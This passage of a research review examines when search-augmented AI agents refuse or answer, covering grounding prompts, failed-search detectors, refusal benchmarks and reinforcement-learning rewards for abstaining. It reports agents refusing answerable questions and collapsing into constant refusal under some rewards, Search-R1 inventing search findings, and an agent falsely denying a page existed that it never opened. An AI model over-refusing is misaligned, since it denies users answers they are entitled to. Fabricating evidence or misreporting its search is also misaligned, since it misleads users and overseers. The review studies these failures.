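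Chandradevan and colleagues recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt for these two models. This suits a company that wants strict grounding for its own sake, since the system prompt instruction produces more refusals. But for Opus on Natural Questions, the tool message gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, so it scores better however heavily wrong answers are penalized. On HotpotQA, the system prompt instruction beats the tool message only if a wrong answer does almost five times as much harm as a right answer does good.

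The rule did not visibly reduce accuracy when the passages were available. On answerable questions, Opus's accuracy rose from 54.1% to 54.9% on Natural Questions and from 58.3% to 61.7% on HotpotQA, and Sonnet gained about one point on each. The largest drop for any agent was two points, for Qwen3-32B on HotpotQA, which could be due to chance. When the passages were deleted, Opus searched more with the rule, about 4.0 times instead of 2.3 on Natural Questions. If one question in ten lacked its passages, the rule would reduce Opus's correct answers on Natural Questions by about 2 per 100 questions overall.

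Even that loss depends on the subject matter. The questions are about public facts in a 2018 Wikipedia, which probably appeared many times in a large model's training data. No model has memorised a private handbook, so a rule against answering from memory would remove few correct answers there. The true error rates are also somewhat lower than the tables show. A check by a language model found that grading by text match recognised refusals reliably but marked some correct answers as wrong.

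Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model whose training never rewarded "unknown", refused less than 1% of the time after the explanation. Instead, it searched more and then made up results. In 72% of its wrong runs after the message, its reasoning included a made-up finding. For instance, after four refusals in a row, it wrote that it had "found out" who Laertes' father was.

In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) found that the stronger of two OpenAI models was more affected by a tool's error message. Their agents had to recover from an expired login and had a tool for logging in again. When the error message also suggested a terminal command that the agents couldn't run, GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate fell from 75% to 6%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 76% to 58%. The results may differ from those for Sonnet and Opus because these tasks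 required an action and couldn't be completed from memory, or because the companies train their models differently.

Even without any special message, models differ in how often they refuse. In *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026), three models of similar size were given the results of the same keyword search on Natural Questions. When the search had missed the relevant paragraph, Apertus 8B refused 5% of the time, Gemma 3 12B 39% and Qwen3.5 9B 55%. A model that refuses readily can also miss questions it could have answered. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant, reports that Qwen3.8 refused 4% of questions when given no documents and 50% when given five retrieved abstracts. If the abstracts lacked the requested value, the model refused, and its overall performance was worse with the abstracts than with no documents.

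### What a real detector costs

The oracle knew which passages were missing, but a real search tool has to infer from its results that a search has failed. The match score is a poor clue, because a passage on parental leave in Germany matches a query about parental leave in Portugal on almost every word. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) tested the best match score as a warning sign with 11 search methods. On queries that required logical reasoning, a successful search got a higher score than a failed one between 52% and 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The gap between the first and last scores on the results list worked better, since a passage that answers the query tends to stand out from the rest.

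Training a detector on past searches also helps, but the benefit may not carry over to new documents. The detector in *Your Retriever Already Knows* (Veselý, Průšek and Franc, 2026) ranked successful searches above failed ones 86% of the time on the kinds of documents it was trained on, and 71% on new kinds. A company might therefore need labelled examples of failed searches in its own files.

Chandradevan and colleagues replaced the oracle with three kinds of detector. The first used statistics of the match scores. The second used a reranker, a model that reads the query and a passage together and rates the match. They set both thresholds to wrongly refuse at most 5% of answerable runs in a calibration set, and gave the reranker a second setting at 10%. The third was a strict language-model judge with no such limit, which removed every passage it judged unable to support an answer and refused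 if none remained. The results for Qwen3-8B are below, with Natural Questions first and HotpotQA second.

| Detector | Deleted-passage runs in which it fired | Deleted-passage questions refused | Answerable runs with a false alarm | Answerable questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 0% | 15%, 12% | 0%, 0% | 31.5%, 28.0% |
| Match scores, 5% limit | 16%, 37% | 26%, 26% | 5%, 7% | 31.1%, 28.3% |
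| Reranker, 5% limit | 26%, 39% | 29%, 32% | 4%, 6% | 31.5%, 30.0% |
| Reranker, 10% limit | 46%, 61% | 45%, 45% | 8%, 11% | 30.7%, 29.7% |
| Strict judge | 61%, 71% | 54%, 57% | 28%, 34% | 30.4%, 27.0% |
| Oracle | 100%, 100% | 91%, 97% | 0%, 0% | 31.5%, 28.0% |

The oracle leaves accuracy on answerable questions unchanged because it is designed never to fire on them. A real detector can avoid false alarms only by letting many failed searches through. It also has to fire consistently, because if it blocks two searches and lets the third through, the agent can take a wrong answer from the third set of passages.

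Across agents, the detectors with a limit raised false alarms in 1–23% of answerable runs, and the strict judge did so in 16–58%. The limits failed to hold partly because the researchers had set them using queries from Qwen3-8B, which searches little. A detector with a 3% chance of a false alarm per search has about an 11% chance of raising at least one over four independent searches, and Haiku averages four to six searches.

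The paper warns that a compliant agent loses the answer with each false refusal, but the measured losses were often smaller than this suggests. Qwen3-8B lost only about one point of accuracy under the strict judge, despite false refusals in about 30% of answerable runs. It would have got many of those questions wrong anyway, and it could search again after a refusal. Other models lost more on HotpotQA, where the judge lowered Haiku's accuracy from 54.0% to 45.3% and Qwen3-32B's from 32.0% to 24.0%. Opus, which ignores refusals, gained four points on Natural Questions, perhaps because the judge removed distracting passages.

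Whether a detector is worth using depends heavily on how many questions lack an answer. With the match-score detector on HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B gave 3.7 points fewer correct answers on answerable questions. On questions whose passages had been deleted, it gave 1.0 point fewer correct answers and 14.0 points fewer wrong ones. If half of all questions lack their passages, the detector breaks even when a wrong answer does about 0.3 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. If one in ten lacks them, that ratio is about 2.5. Both ratios are probably too high, because the detector must also have prevented some wrong answers on answerable questions, and the paper doesn't report those.

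### Deleted passages and real gaps

An answer can remain in a document collection after its known source is deleted. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, examined search results that contained none of the passages officially marked as relevant. A language-model judge still found the answer in 28% of cases with the weakest search method and 72% with the strongest. When the results contain the answer, an agent is right to give it, but a test that assumes the answer is gone would count this as a failure to refuse.

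Chandradevan and colleagues avoided this by deleting every other passage that contained the answer and by choosing their questions strictly. At the last selection step, they had 748 Natural Questions whose answer the search could find. They dropped 491 of them because the answer still appeared in the top 50 results after the main articles had been removed. The remaining questions have answers that are easy to find in one place and hard to find elsewhere. The filter interfered most with Claude models, which often searched for a suspected answer and so kept retrieving passages that it removed.

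Real gaps are messier, and an outdated page or a question with a false premise could affect both the detector and the agent differently. The researchers also excluded yes/no questions and those whose answer is a year or a plain number, so the test could not have included a question like the Lisbon employee's, whose answer is a number of weeks.

### Declining before any query exists

A search tool needs a detector because nobody can list every question that a collection of free text answers. The sales-data system that Wu describes in *Never the Number* had such a list, made up of a few thousand question templates, such as sales of a product family by type of store in a city. For each template, people who knew the data had specified which table to use and how to add up the figures. If a request didn't fit a template, the system wrote no database query but asked for the missing details or suggested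 the closest questions it could answer.

The list also caught questions that sound clear but have no single right answer. In one example, a user asked for sales in premium-tier and standard authorised stores in one city. Some stores belonged to both groups, so adding the two totals would have counted their sales twice. The system asked the user to choose one group, whereas a model that writes its own queries would probably have returned a total.

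The list also excludes questions that the database could answer, so Wu recommends the design only when users can't check the query, the same kinds of question keep coming up, and an error does more harm than a refusal. An analyst who reads database code and explores new questions would be better off with a model that writes queries freely.

We can't calculate a break-even cost for this system because Wu's team never counted how many requests it answered, clarified or declined. The team also built a model that wrote queries directly, but never put it into use because they couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. After about two years, the company began moving to an agent that uses tools to look up names and dates, then writes its own query. The new agent handles more questions and still leaves the arithmetic to the database, but it can again give a fluent wrong answer.

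## Whether refusals fall on the right questions

An agent that refuses 28 of 100 questions may have refused every question its documents can't answer, or none of them. *MARO* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, used 100 questions, ten of which had no answer in the reports. One configuration refused all ten, but it also refused 18 of the 90 answerable questions, so nearly two thirds of its refusals were wrong.

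Checking whether an agent refuses the right questions requires a test that labels each question as answerable or unanswerable. The test measures the share of unanswerable questions the agent correctly refuses and the share of answerable questions it wrongly refuses. Subtracting the second share from the first gives a simple measure of selectivity. An agent that refuses at random scores about zero, however often it refuses, and a perfect agent scores 100 points. The configuration in *MARO* scores 80.

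The two rates still depend on what counts as a refusal. In the first run, another configuration in *MARO* did not plainly refuse any of the ten unanswerable questions, but it hedged on most of them. Whether it looks careful or reckless depends on whether hedges count as refusals or answers. The language model that graded the replies agreed with human graders on which were refusals in only 45 of 80 cases, while a set of fixed rules agreed with them in 67.

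### Passages spoiled on purpose

For *RefusalBench*, Muhamed and colleagues made unanswerable questions by damaging answerable ones. They started with 100 Google queries, each with a Wikipedia passage, that all the leading models in the test answered correctly. Language models then altered the question or the passage following one of 176 recipes, for example by leaving out the name of a chief executive or giving a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. A weak alteration leaves the question answerable, so refusing is an error, but after a medium or strong one the model should refuse. They kept an altered example only if every model that checked it approved. This produced 1,600 examples with a single document, and the same method produced 1,506 with several. A human expert accepted 93.1% of a sample from the first set and 88.3% from the second.

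The researchers tested more than 30 models from 2024 and 2025. On the single-document set, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused over 60% of the answerable ones, so its selectivity was below 36 points. It had answered all the original questions correctly, so the slight damage must have caused most of these false refusals. GPT-4o might therefore be frustrating to use on a handbook full of loose wording, but the 60% doesn't mean it would refuse most ordinary questions.

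Models that answered fewer of the unanswerable questions tended to refuse more of the answerable ones (the correlation between missed and false refusals across models was −0.78). We would expect this pattern if the models differed more in how readily they refuse than in how well they distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

The paper's headline scores are lower than GPT-4o's 4.3% might suggest. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best model on the single-document set, with a refusal accuracy of 73.0%. With several documents, its accuracy fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 was best at 47.4%. These scores count a refusal only if the model also names the right defect. A model gets no credit if it cites missing information when the real problem is an ambiguous word, even though refusing would have spared its user a wrong answer.

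The scores are therefore too pessimistic for an agent whose only refusal is "not found". Models used "missing information" as a catch-all, and it made up a quarter of all their replies on the single-document set. They fairly reliably recognised when information really was missing, but hardly ever identified a mismatch in the level of detail. When models had several documents to read, they also answered far more questions that they should have refused, so labelling doesn't explain the whole drop between the two sets.

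### Two meanings of a false refusal

Whether a refusal is false also depends on which knowledge the agent may use. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) call a refusal excessive if the model could have answered from memory. They first asked the model each question repeatedly without documents to find out which answers it could already give, then added passages, including irrelevant ones chosen to resemble the question.

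Qwen-2.5-7B refused none of the questions it could answer when it was given no passages, but 35.5% of them when it was given ten irrelevant ones. The paper's figures imply that, with the irrelevant passages, it also refused about 37% of the questions it couldn't answer, so the passages made it refuse more often but hardly more selectively.

The researchers then tried two kinds of refusal training. R-tuning teaches a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it previously got wrong. The other adds irrelevant passages to the training examples and teaches the model to answer if it knows the answer without them and refuse otherwise. The table shows how often each version refused.

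| Version of Qwen-2.5-7B | Known questions, ten irrelevant passages | Unknown questions, ten irrelevant passages | All questions, ten irrelevant passages | All questions, one helpful passage and nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal training | 35.5% | about 37% | 36.3% | 0% |
| R-tuning | 67.8% | about 76% | 71.7% | 7.0% |
| Training with irrelevant passages | 27.0% | about 58% | 42.3% | 23.0% |

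If the model may answer from memory, the first two columns matter. Training with irrelevant passages then gives the highest selectivity, about 31 points, compared with 8 for R-tuning and 2 for no training.

Strict grounding reverses the ranking. It counts every refusal as correct when all ten passages are irrelevant, even if the model remembers the answer, and as wrong when one passage contains the answer. Based on the last two columns, R-tuning then scores 65 points, no training scores 36 and training with irrelevant passages scores 19. A company that wanted strict grounding but chose the model with the lowest "over-refusal" score would get a model that refuses almost a quarter of questions when a passage contains the answer.

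### Right answers from insufficient passages

In Zhou and colleagues' test, passages made a model refuse more. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite with larger models. Adding retrieved passages lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%.

The starting points probably explain much of the difference. Without passages, Qwen refused only 2.7% of questions, so its rate had little room to fall. Gemini refused all of them, so its rate could only fall. It was probably reacting to the prompt, since it must have known some of the answers. Many of the added passages also answered the question, and in those cases a refusal would have been false.

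Joren and colleagues define a context as sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. The answer doesn't have to be correct, so nobody needs to know the true answer to apply the label. For example, if someone asks which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition with 93% accuracy on 115 examples labelled by people. It labelled the context insufficient for 55.4% of the questions from MuSiQue, a test in which models combine several facts.

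When the passages were insufficient, models gave wrong answers more often than they refused, especially on questions with several steps. But the leading models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient passages. Many of these answers came from memory. Others were lucky guesses on yes/no questions, or combined a fact in the passage with one the model already knew. Some labels were also wrong.

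Refusing whenever the passages are insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers. A model that answers 35% of these questions correctly gets at most 65% wrong, so refusing them all breaks even only if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least 0.5 times the credit for a right one. For a model that answers 62% correctly, the penalty must be at least 1.6 times the credit. Under strict grounding, refusing these questions would still be right.

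Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence and withheld the answers most likely to be wrong. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the questions in HotpotQA, its precision was over 5 points higher than with confidence alone. The combination didn't help the smaller Gemma 27B on MuSiQue, where the model already got few answers right.

### What search does to refusals

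Some questions have no answer anywhere, and more searching can only turn up distractions. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) collected 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, and matched the two halves for topic and length so that a model couldn't recognise an unanswerable question by its style. The unanswerable ones ask about unknown facts (who won the 2030 World Cup), contain a false premise (how many eggs tigers lay) or leave out a necessary detail (the capital of "Georgia", which could be the country or the US state).

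Nine models answered the questions with and without a Wikipedia search tool. With search, the share of answerable questions they got right rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while the share of unanswerable questions they refused fell from about 54% to 48%. Xie and colleagues conclude that search harms refusal, but one small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of the fall. Among the other eight, correct answers rose by almost 13 points and correct refusals fell by 2.5 points. For most of these models, search was well worth having and made refusals only slightly less selective.

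Whether a model refuses seems to depend more on the retrieved text than on the act of searching. The researchers used a language model to sort passages into those that seemed to support an answer and those that suggested the question had none. For unanswerable questions, models refused 16–20% of the time when the search returned only supporting passages and 89–99% of the time when it returned only discouraging ones. Some of this gap may arise because questions with obvious flaws attract discouraging passages. Adding ten artificial discouraging documents per question to the collection raised refusals of unanswerable questions by only 3.6 points, possibly because those documents ranked too low in the search results to have much effect.

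Discouraging text made up only 13–22% of what the searches returned for unanswerable questions. An encyclopedia lists the winners of past World Cups but is unlikely to state that nobody has won the 2030 one. Similarly, a company handbook lists the benefits the company offers but rarely those it doesn't.

Telling six models with search that refusal is a valid response to an unanswerable question raised the average share of unanswerable questions they refused from 50.2% to 60.2%. Correct answers to answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. The gain in refusals is similar to the 8 points that a prompt rule gave three agents in the deleted-passage test by Chandradevan and colleagues. The effect varied widely between models, so a developer needs to test the instruction on the model they will use. Qwen3-235B refused 16 points more of the unanswerable questions and lost no accuracy, while Llama-3.3-70B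 refused 17 points more but lost 5.5 points of correct answers.

The labels are disputable for questions that leave out a detail. Models refused only 22% of these with search and 28% without. If someone asks for the capital of Georgia, "Tbilisi, if you mean the country" is more useful than a refusal, but a strict grader might count it as an answer. If an employee asks about leave and their office is on record, the question isn't missing a detail, though it would be if a stranger asked it.

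### Whether reasoning helps

Training a model to reason at length before answering can make it worse at refusing unanswerable questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram and the question omits the dog's weight. It compares two models trained to reason, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models from which they were made. The reasoning versions refused 24% less often, on average, when they should have refused. They did worse even on mathematics, where they often made up the missing number. They frequently expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out of the final answer.

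The amount of reasoning seems to matter less than the training. When Kirichenko and colleagues had s1.1 reason for longer, it got more answers right, but the share of questions it correctly refused stayed level or fell, depending on the dataset. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. Muhamed and colleagues found that up to 4,096 extra tokens of reasoning changed Claude Sonnet 4's refusal accuracy by less than one point. In Xie and colleagues' test, o4-mini refused 46.6% of the questions it should have refused at low effort and 45.4% at high effort. That difference is about seven questions and could easily be chance. The compute used per correct response nearly tripled.

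All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and the fault may be fixable. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the result in its title from tests on 500 questions from *AbstentionBench* and 500 from a set of school mathematics problems, some of which lack a necessary fact. If rewarding shorter reasoning improves refusals, then the fall that Kirichenko and colleagues measured came from how developers trained those models, and reasoning need not cause it.

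### True evidence for a different question

In the Lisbon example, the agent's worst option was to report the 16 weeks that the handbook gives for Germany. The passage is true and contains that number, but it answers a similar question, not the one asked. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how often search agents make this mistake. They rewrote benchmark questions slightly so that the answer changed. For instance, a question about the official winner of the Best Picture award became one about the film first announced as the winner. They then added true documents about the rewritten question to the search results and asked the agents the original question.

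Three models each attempted 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average. In the worst case, the research agent Tongyi DeepResearch fell from 69.3% to 52.0% on the xbench benchmark and gave the neighbouring answer 27% of the time. Across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, agents gave the neighbouring answer in 5% to 36% of runs. But with the added documents, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 43.0% to 52.3% on one benchmark. It seldom adopted the neighbouring answer there, and in at least one case it used that answer as a clue.

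Agents were often most easily misled on questions they already found difficult. On xbench, Tongyi gave the neighbouring answer in 21% of runs on questions it had otherwise answered correctly and in 41% of runs on questions it had otherwise got wrong. An agent that refused its weakest answers could have avoided many of these errors. But an instruction to rely on retrieved text wouldn't be enough, because the agents were already relying on it.

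A more direct approach is to tell the agent to keep the question's exact conditions in mind and to state what each piece of evidence supports. With GPT-5 mini on xbench, these instructions reduced neighbouring answers from 20.7% to 14.3%. Accuracy with the added documents rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so most of the avoided errors seem to have become other errors or refusals.

These rates come from documents planted to match the question closely, so they don't indicate how often agents make the mistake in ordinary use. But a company handbook with a separate parental leave page for each country could mislead agents almost as much. The original questions all had answers, so the experiment measures wrong answers, not failures to refuse. An agent asked about leave in Portugal might be more likely to answer from the German page if there were no Portuguese page.

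### Checking that something never happened

Some questions are about whether something happened at all, such as whether anyone wrote a report after a certain customer complaint. To answer "no" responsibly, an agent has to look everywhere the report could be. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) scores agents on this search. The test uses a simulated company with nine systems, including email, chat and a ticket tracker, and a log of 22,530 events over 60 days. Because the company is simulated, the log shows for certain what did and didn't happen. For 39 questions about whether an event took place, Flynt lists the places that an agent must check. The answer counts for 30% of the score and the quality of the search for 70%, so an agent that correctly guesses "no" without a proper search earns little.

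In one case, the question was whether a wiki page involving an employee called Jamie had been created on a certain date. DeepSeek-V4-Pro replied that Jamie had created no such page and that a colleague had made the relevant one. The page did exist, but the agent had never opened it. Flynt gave the question and the reply to two other models to grade. Kimi-K2.6 scored the reply 0.9 out of 1, and ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. Kimi-K2.6 credited the agent with checking "all Confluence activity on that date", which the agent hadn't done.

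The comparison is a little unfair to the graders, since they saw neither the agent's log nor the correct answer. But many companies would grade an agent's replies this way. A false denial is especially hard to catch from the reply alone because there is no quotation or source to look up, as with the coding agents that said real functions didn't exist.

Over all 39 questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.487 without tools and 0.359 with them, equivalent to 19 and 14 correct answers. A difference of five questions is too small to show that the tools did harm. But even when it could search the company's records, the agent did no better than guessing, which would have got about half the questions right because they were a balanced mix of events that had and hadn't happened.

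Flynt's method depends on someone knowing where the evidence would be. That is realistic for a complaint report that is always filed in the same place, but much less so for a decision that somebody might have mentioned in any of a thousand chat threads. If there is a list of places to check, a developer can put it in the agent's instructions and let the agent answer "no" only after checking them all. Otherwise, "not found" is the safer answer.

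### Five unanswerable questions

Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, compared ways of finding information in a 780-page financial report from the Indian state of Gujarat. Most of the report consists of tables with thousands of similar figures. Only five of their 51 questions had no answer in the report. One trap they describe is asking for an interest rate when the relevant table lists only amounts of interest. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers in every case. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

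| How the system searched | Answerable questions right, of 46 | Answerable questions refused, of 46 | Unanswerable questions refused, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with exact text search and file reading | 29 | 0 | 5 |
| The same agent with a more flexible text search | 27 | 1 | 3 |
| One keyword search | 23 | 7 | 3 |
| One search combining keywords and meaning | 13 | 12 | 2 |
| Agent with repeated searches by meaning | 9 | 8 | 5 |
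| One search by meaning | 7 | 11 | 1 |

The last column can't support a ranking, because even an agent that refuses only 57% of such questions in the long run could plausibly refuse five out of five. Tamang and colleagues make the same point and treat the pattern as suggestive at best.

They do, however, dismiss the fact that the agent with repeated searches by meaning refused all five unanswerable questions, because it also refused eight answerable ones and so, in their view, simply tends to refuse. That seems too harsh. If its 13 refusals had fallen at random among the 51 questions, the chance of covering all five unanswerable ones would have been less than one in a thousand, so its refusals were selective. Its real weakness was that most of the answers it gave were wrong.

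The evidence on false refusals is more reliable because there were 46 chances to make one. The same model made 11 false refusals with a single search by meaning and none with exact text search. In 13 cases the search by meaning never found the relevant part of the report, so a refusal could be correct about the passages the model had read even though the report contained the figure. A better search tool fixed this problem, which a different instruction about refusing would not have done.

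### The share of questions without an answer

Researchers choose how many unanswerable questions to include in a test. The share is half in Xie and colleagues' set, about two thirds in the single-document part of *RefusalBench*, and a tenth in both *MARO* and *Beyond Top-K*. None of these figures is an estimate of how often users ask such questions. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their unanswerable questions came from existing benchmarks rather than search logs, so the mix may not match real use.

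The share of unanswerable questions doesn't affect selectivity, because the refusal rates for answerable and unanswerable questions are calculated separately. But it greatly affects how likely a refusal is to be wrong. The configuration in *MARO* refused all the unanswerable questions and 20% of the answerable ones. If half of all questions had no answer, 17% of its refusals would be of answerable questions. At the study's own share of one in ten, the figure is 64%, and at one in fifty it would be 91%. Employees who keep finding the answer in the handbook after a "not found" will soon stop believing the system's refusals.

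The value of permission to refuse, like that of the detectors of failed searches, depends on the share of questions that have no answer. In Xie and colleagues' test, the instruction allowing refusal lost 1.5 correct answers per 100 answerable questions and prevented 10 wrong ones per 100 unanswerable questions. With equal numbers of each, the harm of a wrong answer needs to be at most 0.15 times the value of a correct one for the instruction to be worthwhile, a condition met on almost any view of the harm. This threshold rises to about 1.4 if one question in ten has no answer, and to about 7 if one in fifty has none. Like the detector figures, these thresholds leave out any wrong answers prevented on answerable questions, which would lower them.

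A company can estimate what share of its own questions are unanswerable by sampling real ones and having someone who knows the documents look for the answers, much as Asai and Choi did with Google queries. Measuring how often the agent answers when it should have refused takes more work. A tester needs roughly 100 unanswerable questions to estimate that rate to within about 10 percentage points. If one question in ten is unanswerable, the tester has to check about 1,000 questions to find that many.

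## Training experiments: what happens when refusals are rewarded

A developer who can retrain the model may also reward it for refusing. Developers often train search agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each training question several times, a grader scores the final answers, and training makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

The algorithm in most of these experiments, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares each attempt with the others at the same question. An attempt with reward R gets the advantage

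A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

### Why a reward of 1 or 0 removes refusals

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. In eight attempts, an agent gives two right answers, four wrong ones and two refusals. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong answer or refusal about −0.6. If no attempt is right, all eight earn 0 and nothing changes. This reward can therefore make refusals less likely but never more likely.

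*Search-R1* (2025) trained models to call a search engine while reasoning, with a reward based only on the final answer. Its two models improved on standard retrieval systems by 41% and 20% in relative terms. *ReSearch* (2025) rewarded word overlap with the reference answer and correct formatting. Neither paper rewarded justified refusals.

Liu and colleagues compared the trained model from *ReSearch* with the same model before training on 80 questions, giving both the same permission to refuse. After training, accuracy rose from 41.25% to 51.25%, while refusals fell from 18.75% to 3.65%. An instruction that used to produce refusals may have little effect after such training.

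In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the question is where the director of the film *Winds of the Pampas* was born. An agent with ordinary training found an Argentine director, Ralph Pappier, in its search results and noted that nothing linked him to the film. A second search found no link either, but the agent then stated that Pappier had directed the film and answered "Shanghai, China", his birthplace.

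The same reward can still reduce wrong answers by making the model more accurate. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer Natural Questions from memory. Refusals fell from 6.0% to zero, but correct answers rose from 38.7% to 56.3% and wrong ones fell from 55.3% to 43.7%.

### How a small reward for refusing can backfire

If refusals earn a fixed reward r between 0 and 1, refusing earns more on average than answering whenever p, the chance that an answer is right, is below r. Early in training, an agent that searches badly may have a low p on nearly every question. If it then learns to refuse them all, it never gets the practice that would raise p.

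Zhang and colleagues, who proposed RA-F1 in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with a Wikipedia search tool and a fixed reward, r, for refusing to answer. With r = 0, the agent answered 49.3% of the test questions correctly. With r = 0.05, it refused 99.9% and got none right. With r = 0.2, it refused 92.1% and answered the rest incorrectly.

The threshold rule doesn't fully explain this result, since the r = 0.05 agent settled for about 0.05 points per question when it could have learned to earn 0.49. The rest of the explanation lies in how GRPO scales rewards. In a group that contains only wrong answers and refusals, with a share f of refusals, each refusal has an advantage of

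√((1 − f)/f).

When a group contains no right answer, the refusal reward r cancels out of the advantage. With 2 refusals among 16 attempts, a refusal's advantage is about 2.6 whether r is 0.05 or 0.8, so a tiny reward encourages refusing as strongly as a large one. When at least one of the 16 attempts is right, the mean reward is at least 1/16, or 0.0625, so a refusal worth 0.05 is below average and becomes less likely. The push towards constant refusal must therefore have come from groups with no right answer.

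Gao and colleagues gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, most groups of attempts that mixed refusals with other outcomes contained only refusals and wrong answers. With 64 questions per training step, the model soon refused everything. All attempts then earned the same reward, so learning stopped. They call this the "abstention trap".

A model can also lose the ability to refuse. Gao and colleagues trained a model in two stages, first with only right-or-wrong rewards and then with a reward for refusals. By the second stage the model never refused, so it never received the new reward and its refusal rate stayed at zero.

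What a model learns before this training can determine whether it ends up refusing often or almost never. Zhang and colleagues made 30% of the training questions unanswerable. A model trained directly on this mixture refused 52.2% of the test questions. A model that had first imitated 5,000 successful search sessions by a stronger model refused only 1.8%.

Constant refusal isn't always a training failure, though. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions, with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.3 for a refusal. Under this scoring, refusing is better on average when the chance of being right is below 65%. Granite 2B, which had been right 46.8% of the time, learned to refuse every question. That scores 0.3 per question, compared with about −0.06 for answering everything at its original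 accuracy. The refusal reward was too high for a model of its ability, although a model that answered only the questions it was likely to get right could have scored more than 0.3. Qwen3 4B kept answering more than half the questions. Its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% of all questions, and its correct ones from 67.5% to 48.0%. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences between settings mean little.

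*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically. (The KL anchor is a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.) The paper proposes rewarding the model for correct answers and for reporting its confidence accurately, instead of treating refusal as one of its actions. A developer could then choose a confidence cut-off for refusals after training.

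### Tying the reward to the question's difficulty

Zhang and colleagues' own method, AWA-RL, gives a larger reward for refusing a hard question than an easy one. It sets the reward in three steps:

1. A version of the agent without refusal training attempts each training question several times. Its success rate is the estimate p, with a minimum of 0.05.
2. The base reward for refusing is 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, refusing earns about 0.45 on a question with p = 0.05, 0.21 at p = 0.3 and 0.02 at p = 0.9.
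3. During training, the method compares the actual refusal rate with the average base reward, which serves as the expected rate. Too many refusals lower the reward, possibly to −1, and too few raise it. If the expected rate is 25% and the actual rate is 50%, a base reward of 0.2 drops to −0.2, which is worse than the 0 for a wrong answer.

The third step discourages constant refusal. To keep the reward stable, the method averages the refusal rate over recent steps and ignores small changes.

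When p is accurate and the refusal rate is on target, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing if p > 1 − p^γ. The threshold is 50% at γ = 1 and about 25% at γ = 0.2. These thresholds correspond to error penalties of c = 1 and c ≈ 0.33, so the "courage" setting is another way to choose c.

The table shows averages over three sets of questions that require several facts. All these agents first imitated the stronger model's searches. Each wrong-answer rate is the share of questions left after subtracting correct answers and refusals. The break-even costs compare each agent with the one in the first row.

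| Reward for refusing | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | – |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | about 0.39 |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 13.3% | 44.1% | about 0.42 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | about 0.15 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | about 0.34 |

The fairest comparison is between the fixed reward of 0.2 and AWA-RL at γ = 0.2, because their wrong-answer rates are almost equal. AWA-RL answered 4.1 percentage points more questions correctly. It also avoided collapse even when trained without the imitation stage, answering 45.9% of questions correctly and refusing 24.6% at the same setting.

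AWA-RL's advantage over the fixed reward mostly disappears among more cautious agents. At c = 1, AWA-RL with γ = 1 scores 29.9 points per 100 questions, and the fixed reward of 0.8 scores 29.3. AWA-RL with γ = 0.2, which Zhang and colleagues prefer because it has the highest RA-F1, scores 25.0. The fixed reward of 0.8 beats that setting when c is above about 0.7.

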